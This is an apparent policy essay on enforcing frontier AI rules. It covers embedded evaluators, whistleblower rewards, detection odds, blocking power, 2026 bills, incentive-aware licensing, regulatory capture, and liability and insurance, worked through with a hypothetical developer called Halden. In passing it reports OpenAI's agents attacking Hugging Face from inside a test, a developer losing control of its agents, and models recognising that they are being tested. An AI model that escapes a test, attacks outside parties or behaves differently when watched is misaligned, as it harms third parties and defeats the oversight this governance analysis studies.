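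In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same document was less confident and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

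The public learned this conclusion without most of the evidence for it. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep them from competitors but a poor one to keep them from a regulator bound by confidentiality, and no regulator had a right to the full version.

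OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower access for four organizations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's pilot was to last six weeks from early December. OpenAI would approve the staff who took part and decide on any request for more access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but it can give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

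Apollo negotiated a longer stay, with six people for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to describe the limits of its own work as essential. The right is useful because it keeps a company from blocking an embarrassing finding in secret.

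Goodfire's job is closer to consulting. It studies the inner workings of models and gives its findings mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several safety researchers said this fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the evaluators' access over time.

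*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues more broadly that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges is right about authority, but METR's report is evidence that such evaluators can be useful, because in it METR told readers that Anthropic's public statement had been more reassuring than its private one.

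A statute could supply the missing authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its principles for legislation. To resemble bank supervision, such a law would have to let the regulator choose the evaluators, give the regulator their unredacted findings, and stop the company from removing the evaluators. Until such a law exists, a developer planning a serious violation can end the evaluators' visit beforehand.

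### Whistleblowers

Employees already have the access that outside evaluators must negotiate for. An engineer who forwards a test log can give a regulator more information than a year of formal requests would, and the company has no chance to redact it first. Whether an engineer forwards the log depends on what they risk by doing it.

SB 53 forbids large developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires an anonymous channel for raising concerns inside the company. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and is less helpful when the conduct is dangerous but legal. Since August 2026, EU law has protected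 people who report breaches of the AI Act.

Neither pays them anything. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, offers people who report violations up to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In the year to September 2026, it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, an average of about $2.4 million each, up from 48 awards worth $60 million the year before (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

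These figures show that people with inside knowledge come forward and that their information leads to penalties, but not how many would have come forward without an award. They also don't measure how well the SEC was enforcing the law that year, because awards often follow cases that began years earlier. While awards rose, the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). If that decline continues, future awards will probably shrink too.

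A reward that is a share of the penalty works only if the penalty is large. Thirty percent of California's maximum fine is $300,000, and a researcher at a frontier developer may own stock worth far more. The SEC's programme would pay nothing on such a fine, since it applies only to cases with sanctions above $1 million. At the EU's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover, a fine on Halden could reach $1.2 billion, and the same share would be $360 million. A low cap on fines therefore weakens deterrence both by making violations cheap and by leaving too little money to reward the people who could expose them. A legislature that won't raise its fines could offer fixed rewards from public funds instead.

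Rewards can also backfire if the payment grows with the fine, because an employee who notices a small violation then has a reason to wait until it becomes a large one. Waiting may be tolerable in a case of accounting fraud, but it is dangerous when a company is guarding a model weakly. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying more for early reports.

Employees also can't report what they don't see or understand. A company can confine a sensitive project to a few people who own a lot of its shares. LawAI notes that AI already writes most of the code at frontier developers, and as AI agents also take over more of the experiments, fewer people will be able to notice that something is wrong.

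### Combining the channels

No channel has to catch every violation if others catch some of what it misses. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the chances that each of three channels detects a given violation. If the channels are independent, meaning that a violation that escapes one is no more likely than usual to escape the others, the chance that at least one detects it is

D = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃).

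Suppose Halden deliberately skips a required test. It won't file an incident report, so the regulator has to rely on the other channels. Say embedded evaluators would catch 40 percent of such violations, an outside audit 30 percent, and whistleblowers 30 percent. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that all three miss the violation is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294, so D is about 0.71.

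A detected violation is punished only if prosecution, conviction and a sanction follow. In the earlier example, the chances of these steps were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.36. With a maximum fine of $4 billion and a gain of $1 billion, Halden obeys only if the overall chance of punishment, including the chance of detection, exceeds 0.25.

| Channels | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment | Enough to deter Halden? |
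|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 0.40 | 0.14 | No |
| Evaluators and audit | 0.58 | 0.21 | No |
| Evaluators, audit and whistleblowers | 0.71 | 0.254 | Just |
| All three, with a shared blind spot | 0.64 | 0.23 | No |

The last row drops the assumption that the channels are independent. It assumes instead that one in five violations happens in a closed project, with its own servers and a few loyal staff, which none of the three channels covers. Each channel still detects the same share of violations overall, so its detection rate for the visible ones must be higher, at 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. The chance of detecting a visible violation is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.80. But only four-fifths of violations are visible, so D falls to 0.64 and Halden is better off skipping the test.

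The extra channels add almost nothing when the blind spot is larger. If 60 percent of violations were hidden and the evaluators caught all the others, D would be 0.4, the same as with evaluators alone.

Real detection channels probably share blind spots. Evaluators and auditors both depend on the company for access, and they learn what to look for from employees, who are also the potential whistleblowers. The averages above also overstate the regulator's chance of detecting a violation, because they assume its location is random. If Halden knows that nobody can see into the closed project, it will put the violation there, where the chance of detection is zero.

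A weak method of detecting violations in the hidden project can therefore help more than a large improvement elsewhere. A method that caught only 30 percent of the hidden violations, and none of the visible ones, would raise D from 0.64 to 0.70, just enough to deter Halden again. To get the same result without looking into the hidden project, the evaluators would have to raise their overall detection rate from 40 to about 55 percent. The regulator's best options for reaching the project are to offer a reward large enough to tempt someone on it to talk, or to monitor the chips it runs on, which doesn't depend on anyone at Halden talking.

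## Power to stop a dangerous model before harm occurs

Better detection makes a fine more likely, but the fine still comes after the violation and often after the harm. That is good enough for most offences, such as illegal fishing, where a single violation does limited harm. If each of ten developers independently has a 95 percent chance of obeying a rule, the chance that at least one breaks it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If that rule forbids releasing a model that can help an amateur make a pandemic virus, a single violation could cause millions of deaths that a fine cannot undo.

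Fines also can't prevent every honest mistake. The threat of a fine gives Halden a reason to test its models carefully. But if Halden wrongly concludes from those tests that a model is safe, it expects no penalty and releases the model. *Blocking power*, the legal authority to prevent, pause or reverse the training or release of a model, can work even when the developer sees nothing wrong.

### Who has to prove what

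Governments have several ways to stop a product early. They differ mainly in who carries the burden of proof and in what happens if nobody decides in time.

| Tool | Who must prove what | If nobody decides in time | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer proves that the model is safe enough | No release | Months or years |
| Mandatory test | The developer proves only that the model took the test | Release | Weeks |
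| Waiting period | The government finds grounds to object | Release when the period ends | Fixed in advance |
| Emergency order | The agency points to signs of serious danger and justifies itself afterwards | Release | Hours or days |
| Court injunction | The government convinces a judge that serious harm is likely | Release | Days to months |

Medicines need a licence, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts the typical time for a drug to get through American or European regulation at seven to eight years. A licence for AI would have to work far faster or it would hold back nearly everything. Merger law instead uses a waiting period. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and the government must go to court to block the merger.

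Emergency orders are quick once an agency has decided to act. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the plane's second crash. But it took both crashes, which together killed 346 people, to produce the evidence. Injunctions can be slow even when the government asks for a temporary one. Florida's request against OpenAI, for example, had gone more than two months without a reported ruling.

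The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the national institute tests Halden's model and gets instructions for a nerve agent in 3 attempts out of 100, and its chemists disagree about whether the instructions would work. If Halden needs a licence, it has to wait until the chemists settle the question. If the government has to seek an injunction instead, it will probably lose, and the model will go on sale in April.

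### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can block a safe model or clear a dangerous one, and with any given test, reducing one error increases the other. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 models come up for review and 20 of them are dangerous. The standard test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones. The regulator therefore blocks 18 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, and clears 2 dangerous ones.

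Nearly three-quarters of the blocked models are safe, which would make the regulator look incompetent. But it may still be right to block them. Let B be the cost of blocking a safe model, D the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and r the probability that a particular model is dangerous. Blocking is the better choice when

rD > (1 − r)B.

For a flagged model, r is 18/67, or 0.27, so blocking is worthwhile if D is more than about 2.7 times B.

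The next table sets B at $1 billion and adds a stricter reading of the test, which flags 95 percent of dangerous models but also 20 percent of safe ones. The last three columns give the total cost of both errors, in billions of dollars, for three values of D.

| Policy | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | D = $10 billion | D = $100 billion | D = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
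| Release everything | 20 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Standard test | 2 | 49 | 69 | 249 | 2,049 |
| Stricter reading | 1 | 196 | 206 | 296 | 1,196 |
| Block everything | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

The standard test is the best policy for the two smaller harms. If the harm would be $1 trillion, blocking every model is cheaper, because a model that passes the test still has a 2 in 933 chance of being dangerous. The expected harm from clearing it is about $2.1 billion, more than the cost of blocking it. To justify clearing any model at that level of harm, the test would have to catch more than 95 percent of dangerous models without flagging more safe ones. The value of blocking power therefore depends on how accurate the tests are, and the detection rate may fall well below 90 percent if models recognize that they are being tested.

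The harms of blocking a model and of releasing it can be hard to separate. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Blocking such a model leaves those vulnerabilities unrepaired, and releasing it could show attackers where they are. Letting selected defenders use it first reduces both harms. A block also does less harm if it is short rather than permanent, and a dangerous release does less if the developer can still withdraw the model.

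### Choosing the trigger

A law needs a *trigger*, a fact about a model or company that makes the law apply. The usual trigger is training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. But a developer with better methods may reach a dangerous capability with less compute. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations and concedes that lawmakers may later need to add one based on capabilities.

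Senator Mark Warner's July bill defines frontier models by capability. In the text published by Senator Warner's office (2026), a frontier model is one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that "could be modified" to do so. This definition describes the danger directly, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. The developer will normally run that first test, and it has a reason to find that the model doesn't qualify. A low compute threshold could solve this by determining who must run the capability tests, and the results would determine who faces the stricter rules.

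A trigger based on use works well for a program that screens job applicants, because the use is known when an employer buys it. Such a trigger does little for a general-purpose model, whose worst uses appear only after release.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposed regulating the largest developers as companies. The rules could apply once a company's annual spending on AI research passes a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the risk comes from how a company trains, guards and uses its models internally, which a rule about one finished model would miss. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out from inside a test, supports their argument. A spending threshold is also harder to game than one based on the compute used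 for a single model, and it exempts small companies.

Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory that spent $800 million a year and earned $100 million would be exempt from every obligation, however dangerous its model. The financial thresholds protect start-ups, but they leave a gap that will matter more as dangerous capabilities become cheaper to develop.

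### Banning an outcome

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities. An inspector can't find such a system before it exists, and may be too late once it does. A ban on causing a pandemic would have the same defect, because people could check only afterwards whether one had occurred. To prevent either outcome, officials need something they can look for beforehand.

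The bill addresses this by also banning systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objected that this would cover systems already in use. Any early warning sign has this problem to some degree, because it has to appear before the danger does, so it will also appear in systems that never become dangerous. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A pause is much easier to enforce than the ban, since inspectors can look for large training runs.

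In November, Casar described a narrower ban on *recursive self-improvement*, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This would ban an activity, which inspectors can at least try to observe. But the line is hard to draw now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that a duty to monitor it can't bind anyone until there is one.

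Other bills define the danger by its effects but attach duties to the risk of those effects. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, counts a model evading its developer's control among the events that make a risk catastrophic. It excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form elsewhere. The exclusion is sensible, but it means an enforcer must show both that a model explains how to make a weapon and that people couldn't have found much the same explanation with a search engine.

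### The 2026 proposals

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, both proposed federal rules in June 2026, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to block or reverse releases that failed safety tests. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also called for mandatory testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models by agreement with developers, would run the tests. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would make the final decision.

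| Proposal | Trigger | Who examines the model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus high revenue or research spending | Independent evaluators, with a government agency reviewing their work | Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, and bans on release |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | The "most capable" models, with no threshold given | CAISI | "Enforceable consequences", with no amount given |
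| Warner's bill (S. 5061, July 2026) | Capability to do serious harm | The National Security Agency (NSA) | At least $100,000 a day |
| Hawley's bill (S. 2938, September 2025) | Scale of training | The Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |

Anthropic's framework is more cautious than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. It lists four violations that would let an agency act:

- The developer failed to complete or publish a required report or evaluation.
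- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

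One of the optional safeguards would forbid the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. If the developer and a qualified evaluator both wrongly cleared a model, the agency would have no grounds to stop it, even if its own experts were alarmed. The framework also doesn't clearly require the independent review to finish before release. Developers would publish test results when they release a model, but the evaluator's main task is to review a risk report published every six months. Halden could therefore probably sell its nerve-agent model in April and not face the agency until the summer.

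Amodei went further in November with five principles for legislation, which include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement. He would let the government block risky training as well as release, and would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Power over training would cover the stage at which OpenAI lost control of its agents. Anthropic's June remedies would cover that stage only indirectly. The principles are an outline by a company's chief executive, and no legislature has adopted them.

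OpenAI's blueprint has no comparable power. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan argues that the rule would constrain developers least when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Automatic permission also gives a developer with a doubtful model a reason to submit it when the agency is busiest. Khan also notes that a related House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with industry salaries.

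A deadline does serve a purpose, because an agency that can delay forever can block a model without giving reasons or facing an appeal. OpenAI's plan also avoids giving a single official a veto over what companies may publish, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim. The closest the blueprint comes to a power to stop a model is a ban on unevaluated models on government systems, which affects only one customer, the government.

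Warner's bill would require developers to register a frontier model and give the NSA its parameters at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available. At that minimum, the fines would take more than 27 years to match the $1 billion that Halden gains from an early release. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, described in Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sets a minimum of $1 million a day, which would take less than three years. But a daily fine keeps growing, so it gives a developer a reason to stop that a single capped fine doesn't.

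Neither bill has got far. The Senate sent Hawley's to its Commerce Committee in September 2025 and Warner's, introduced on 21 July 2026, to the same committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)*. Warner and Senator Brian Schatz have also proposed an AI Safety Board. After the summer's incidents, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

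The strongest federal power under discussion was in a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could be a bad trade if the override came first. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI has the methods to replace them. OpenAI wants federal law to displace state rules on "the same frontier safety risks", and if courts read that phrase broadly, it might cover claims like the one California brought over OpenAI's agents. Anthropic would keep state law in force unless the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and even then would preserve older kinds of claims.

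### Making unsafe companies lose by entering

A regulator might not need to identify every bad model if it could make selling one unprofitable. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that limits its earnings based on how its model does in tests. The aim is for companies with compliant models to expect a profit and for the others to expect a loss, so that the others choose to stay out.

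Suppose a company pays a $10 million fee and may earn up to $100 million if its model passes, but nothing if it fails. A non-compliant model with an 8 percent chance of passing by luck brings in $8 million on average, less than the fee. A compliant model with a 60 percent chance brings in $60 million on average. The scheme works as long as no non-compliant model has more than a 10 percent chance of passing (the fee divided by the maximum earnings). A regulator with a less reliable test can raise the fee or lower the maximum earnings.

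Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme can separate every compliant company from every non-compliant one only if borderline cases and any random mixture of non-compliant models also count as non-compliant. Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions with these properties a *credal set*.

Many ordinary rules do not meet the condition. For example, a rule might fail any model that gives dangerous answers to at least 6 percent of biology questions or at least 6 percent of hacking questions. If one of Halden's models gives dangerous answers to 10 percent of the biology questions and none of the hacking questions, and another does the reverse, both fail. But if Halden sends each question to one of the two at random, the combined service gives dangerous answers to 5 percent of each kind and passes, although neither model has improved.

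The regulator could treat all such mixtures as violations, but it would then also reject a single model that scored 5 percent on each. Or it could set one limit on the average, say 4 percent. Halden's two models and their mixture all average 5 percent, so all three would fail. But a model could then give dangerous answers to 7 percent of the biology questions and still pass if it gave none to the hacking questions. Regulators tend to write checklists because they don't want good results on one danger to offset bad results on another, and checklists usually break the condition.

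The experiments are small. In one, a simulated company mixed three prohibited patterns of results and got a licence from a regulator that checked only for each pattern separately. Entry became unprofitable when the regulator also prohibited mixtures. In another, image classifiers had to tell water birds from land birds after training on pictures in which 95 percent of the water birds appeared against water. A classifier that relied on the background never earned back its fee of 15 units, while one trained to avoid that shortcut reached the maximum of 250.

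The scheme would suit rules on fairness or accuracy better than rules against catastrophic harm. It assumes that companies respond rationally to expected profit, and it doesn't physically stop anyone from entering. A company chasing a $2 trillion prize might accept a loss on its licence, or use the model internally and never sell it. In the example above, a non-compliant company that entered anyway would still have an 8 percent chance of passing. That chance is tolerable for a bad image classifier, but the government would still need the power to stop a model that could help start a pandemic.

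### Capture and overreach

Critics of blocking power worry about *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A captured agency can go easy on the companies it knows or enforce rules that keep new competitors out. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that after Amodei published his November principles, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

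Aircraft certification gives this worry some support. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and a 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee partly blamed conflicts of interest and weak FAA oversight for the plane's crashes. AI regulators are likely to depend on the industry even more. Khan notes that CAISI would have to hire people from frontier developers because few others have the expertise, and that OpenAI's plan has CAISI develop its tests together with the companies. In her view, whoever writes the measurements decides what the law means in practice, so even a neutral statute would in effect let the industry regulate itself if it relied on the industry's benchmarks.

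She recommends that the agency publish its methods, have independent experts check them, and keep the final say over them. Staff who move between the agency and the companies should face conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods. She also questions whether private evaluators are needed at all, because the government would have only about five frontier developers to assess. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which resembles the reform that worked in Gujarat.

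The charge that rules keep competitors out is weaker when the rules apply only to very large companies. Khan warns, though, that testing could act as a tollbooth for a start-up just as it reaches the frontier. Public funding for evaluations would reduce that cost. Industry would still have influence if the decision were left to the developer, because the company would be the only judge of its own model. More than a dozen organizations made a similar point when they asked the Senate in a September letter to have the government, not AI companies, set binding standards. The letter was published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

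Government overreach is a different danger. An official who can block a model can also use that power to punish a company for its politics, or to help a rival by delaying the model's release. Even officials acting in good faith would find the power hard to use well. Amodei grants that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry, and that a technology's effects may become clear only when it's too late to control them easily. He thinks these arguments favoured disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024, but that the risks are now definite enough to justify binding rules.

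Washington's existing oversight of new models has already raised the worry about arbitrary power. In August 2026, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of unpredictable treatment and opaque standards for judging national security risks (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators are political opponents of the administration. But the review they criticized is voluntary, and a company facing a compulsory one would have even more reason to want published standards.

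Anthropic proposes limiting the power to specific violations, applying the same standards to all models of similar capability, and giving developers a fast appeal. It also suggests making the agency sue for a remedy instead of imposing one. These safeguards all protect companies from abuse of the power, but a lawsuit could take too long to prevent the harm. For imminent threats, the framework therefore mentions temporary orders that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

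Longer halts could require stronger evidence. If delay costs Halden $10 million a day, wrongly halting a safe model for 30 days costs $300 million. If releasing a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm, that halt is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.3 percent, provided the agency can find out within the 30 days whether it is. For a 100-day halt, the threshold is about 1 percent. A law could reasonably let the agency order a 30-day halt after one alarming test but require it to convince a judge before extending the halt.

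## Liability and insurance when the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Even if no agency stops a dangerous model, its victims can sue the developer. The prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to take precautions, without an official having to decide which ones are worthwhile.

Suppose Halden's AI agents might escape from a test and do $2 billion of damage to other companies. Halden can choose among four levels of security.

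| Security | Yearly cost | Chance of an escape in a year | Expected harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $200 million | $200 million |
| Basic | $20 million | 4% | $80 million | $100 million |
| Strong | $50 million | 1% | $20 million | $70 million |
| Extreme | $100 million | 0.5% | $10 million | $110 million |

If Halden must pay for all the harm it causes, strong security is the cheapest choice for the company as well as for society. Extreme security would cost another $50 million to prevent $10 million of harm. If Halden pays for none of the harm, it buys no security at all.

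This assumes *strict liability*, under which Halden pays however careful it was. In most American accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the company took less than reasonable care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) notes that courts in practice judge reasonable care by comparing the company with the rest of its industry. If every developer has basic security, Halden can have the same and owe nothing, leaving the victims with $80 million of expected harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays even after taking reasonable precautions.

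### When the company can't pay

Even strict liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. A defendant in this position is *judgment-proof*, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986.

Suppose Halden is worth $500 billion, and its models carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. But Halden can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million, or 5 percent of the harm. Now suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of catastrophe. It saves society $5 billion a year but saves Halden only $250 million, so Halden doesn't take it. In general, if a company is worth W and might do harm H, a precaution that lowers the probability by Δ is worth ΔH to society and ΔW to the company. Here H is 20 times W, so Halden will take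 only precautions that save society at least $20 for every dollar they cost.

Liability creates even less incentive for precautions that limit the size of a catastrophe. If Halden could keep the damage to $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, it would go bankrupt either way, so it has no financial reason to spend anything on limiting the damage. Weil made the same point in the magazine Noema with the example of an AI system that kills a million people.

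The 5 percent may also overstate what liability adds. A developer that caused a $10 trillion catastrophe would probably lose its customers and its licence to operate, so its shareholders would lose most of their money even if nobody sued.

Companies have already faced claims larger than they could pay. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* cites the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, which faced at least $40 trillion in potential claims. Trout also reports strong evidence from pollution studies that companies behave worse when they can't pay for the damage.

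Trout nevertheless doubts that this is the AI industry's main problem. He considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and concluded that Microsoft or Alphabet could easily pay it, while many start-ups could not. He guessed that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act differently even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence matter more. He may be right about a $20 billion accident, but no AI company could pay for a $10 trillion one.

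### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a developer causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, and the accident shows that it also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

The punitive damages award depends on N, the expected uninsurable harm. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* defines N as the estimate a reasonable person would have made from the information the developer had or should have had, so a developer can't lower the award by failing to investigate the risks.

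In Halden's case, $9.5 trillion of the $10 trillion is beyond its means. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, N is $9.5 billion a year. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a warning case, such as an escape that does $50 million of damage. For Halden's expected payments to equal N, the punitive damages in that case must be

N/k = $9.5 billion/0.1 = $95 billion,

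where k is the chance of a warning case. Halden could pay this, and it would now take the $1 billion precaution if that also halved the chance of a warning case, because its expected punitive damages would fall by $4.75 billion.

If warning cases are rarer, with k at 1 percent, the award would have to be $950 billion, and Halden would again be judgment-proof. The award stays below $500 billion only if a warning case is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe. Some catastrophes may give no warning that a court could use, for example if a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to do great harm.

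Halden could also prevent the warning cases without preventing the catastrophe, for example by stopping its agents from attacking companies that would sue but not fixing the underlying fault. Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This condition is sensible, but the two sides' experts would also have to argue over how far it was met.

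They would already disagree about N. If Halden's experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the award would fall from $95 billion to $950 million. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value and would let juries choose within the range of reasonable estimates. The highest of those estimates could be a hundred times the lowest, so Halden would have trouble predicting what carelessness would cost it. Halden would also have a reason to keep high estimates of risk out of its own documents.

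The hardest condition to meet is that a court must be willing to award the money. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. For a $50 million accident, nine times the compensation is $450 million, less than half of one percent of the $95 billion needed. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is a better precedent for Weil. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But Halden's award would be 1,900 times the compensation and would rest on a catastrophe that never happened. Legislation could remove some of these obstacles but not the constitutional limit. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil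 is highly confident about the gaps in current law but calls his remedies much more controversial.

The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of warning case he has in mind, because it did limited damage but showed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. California's suit over it seeks civil penalties and a court order, so it won't test his theory.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) still argues that liability should come first. He was replying to three other scholars, who saw it as a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. He argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while other people bear most of the risk, and that liability directly addresses this central problem. In a blog post published by the Institute for Law & AI, a strong supporter of liability concedes that it does little for safety research. Competitors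 can use one company's discoveries for free, so each company still has a reason to do too little research.

### When insurers act as regulators

Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Insurance can give a small company the same incentive to reduce risk as a company rich enough to pay for the harm. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $5 billion of harm. Without insurance, it can lose only the $1 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. If the law requires $5 billion of cover, the premium will be at least $50 million a year. Halving the risk could then save the start-up $25 million a year, compared with $5 million without insurance.

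This doesn't work for Halden. Halden could already pay $20 billion in losses on its own, so a $20 billion policy puts no more money at stake, and $20 billion is 0.2 percent of the $10 trillion catastrophe. For a company that size, insurance helps only if the insurer acts to avoid a claim, which it can do by inspecting the company, charging more for bad practices, or refusing cover until the company improves.

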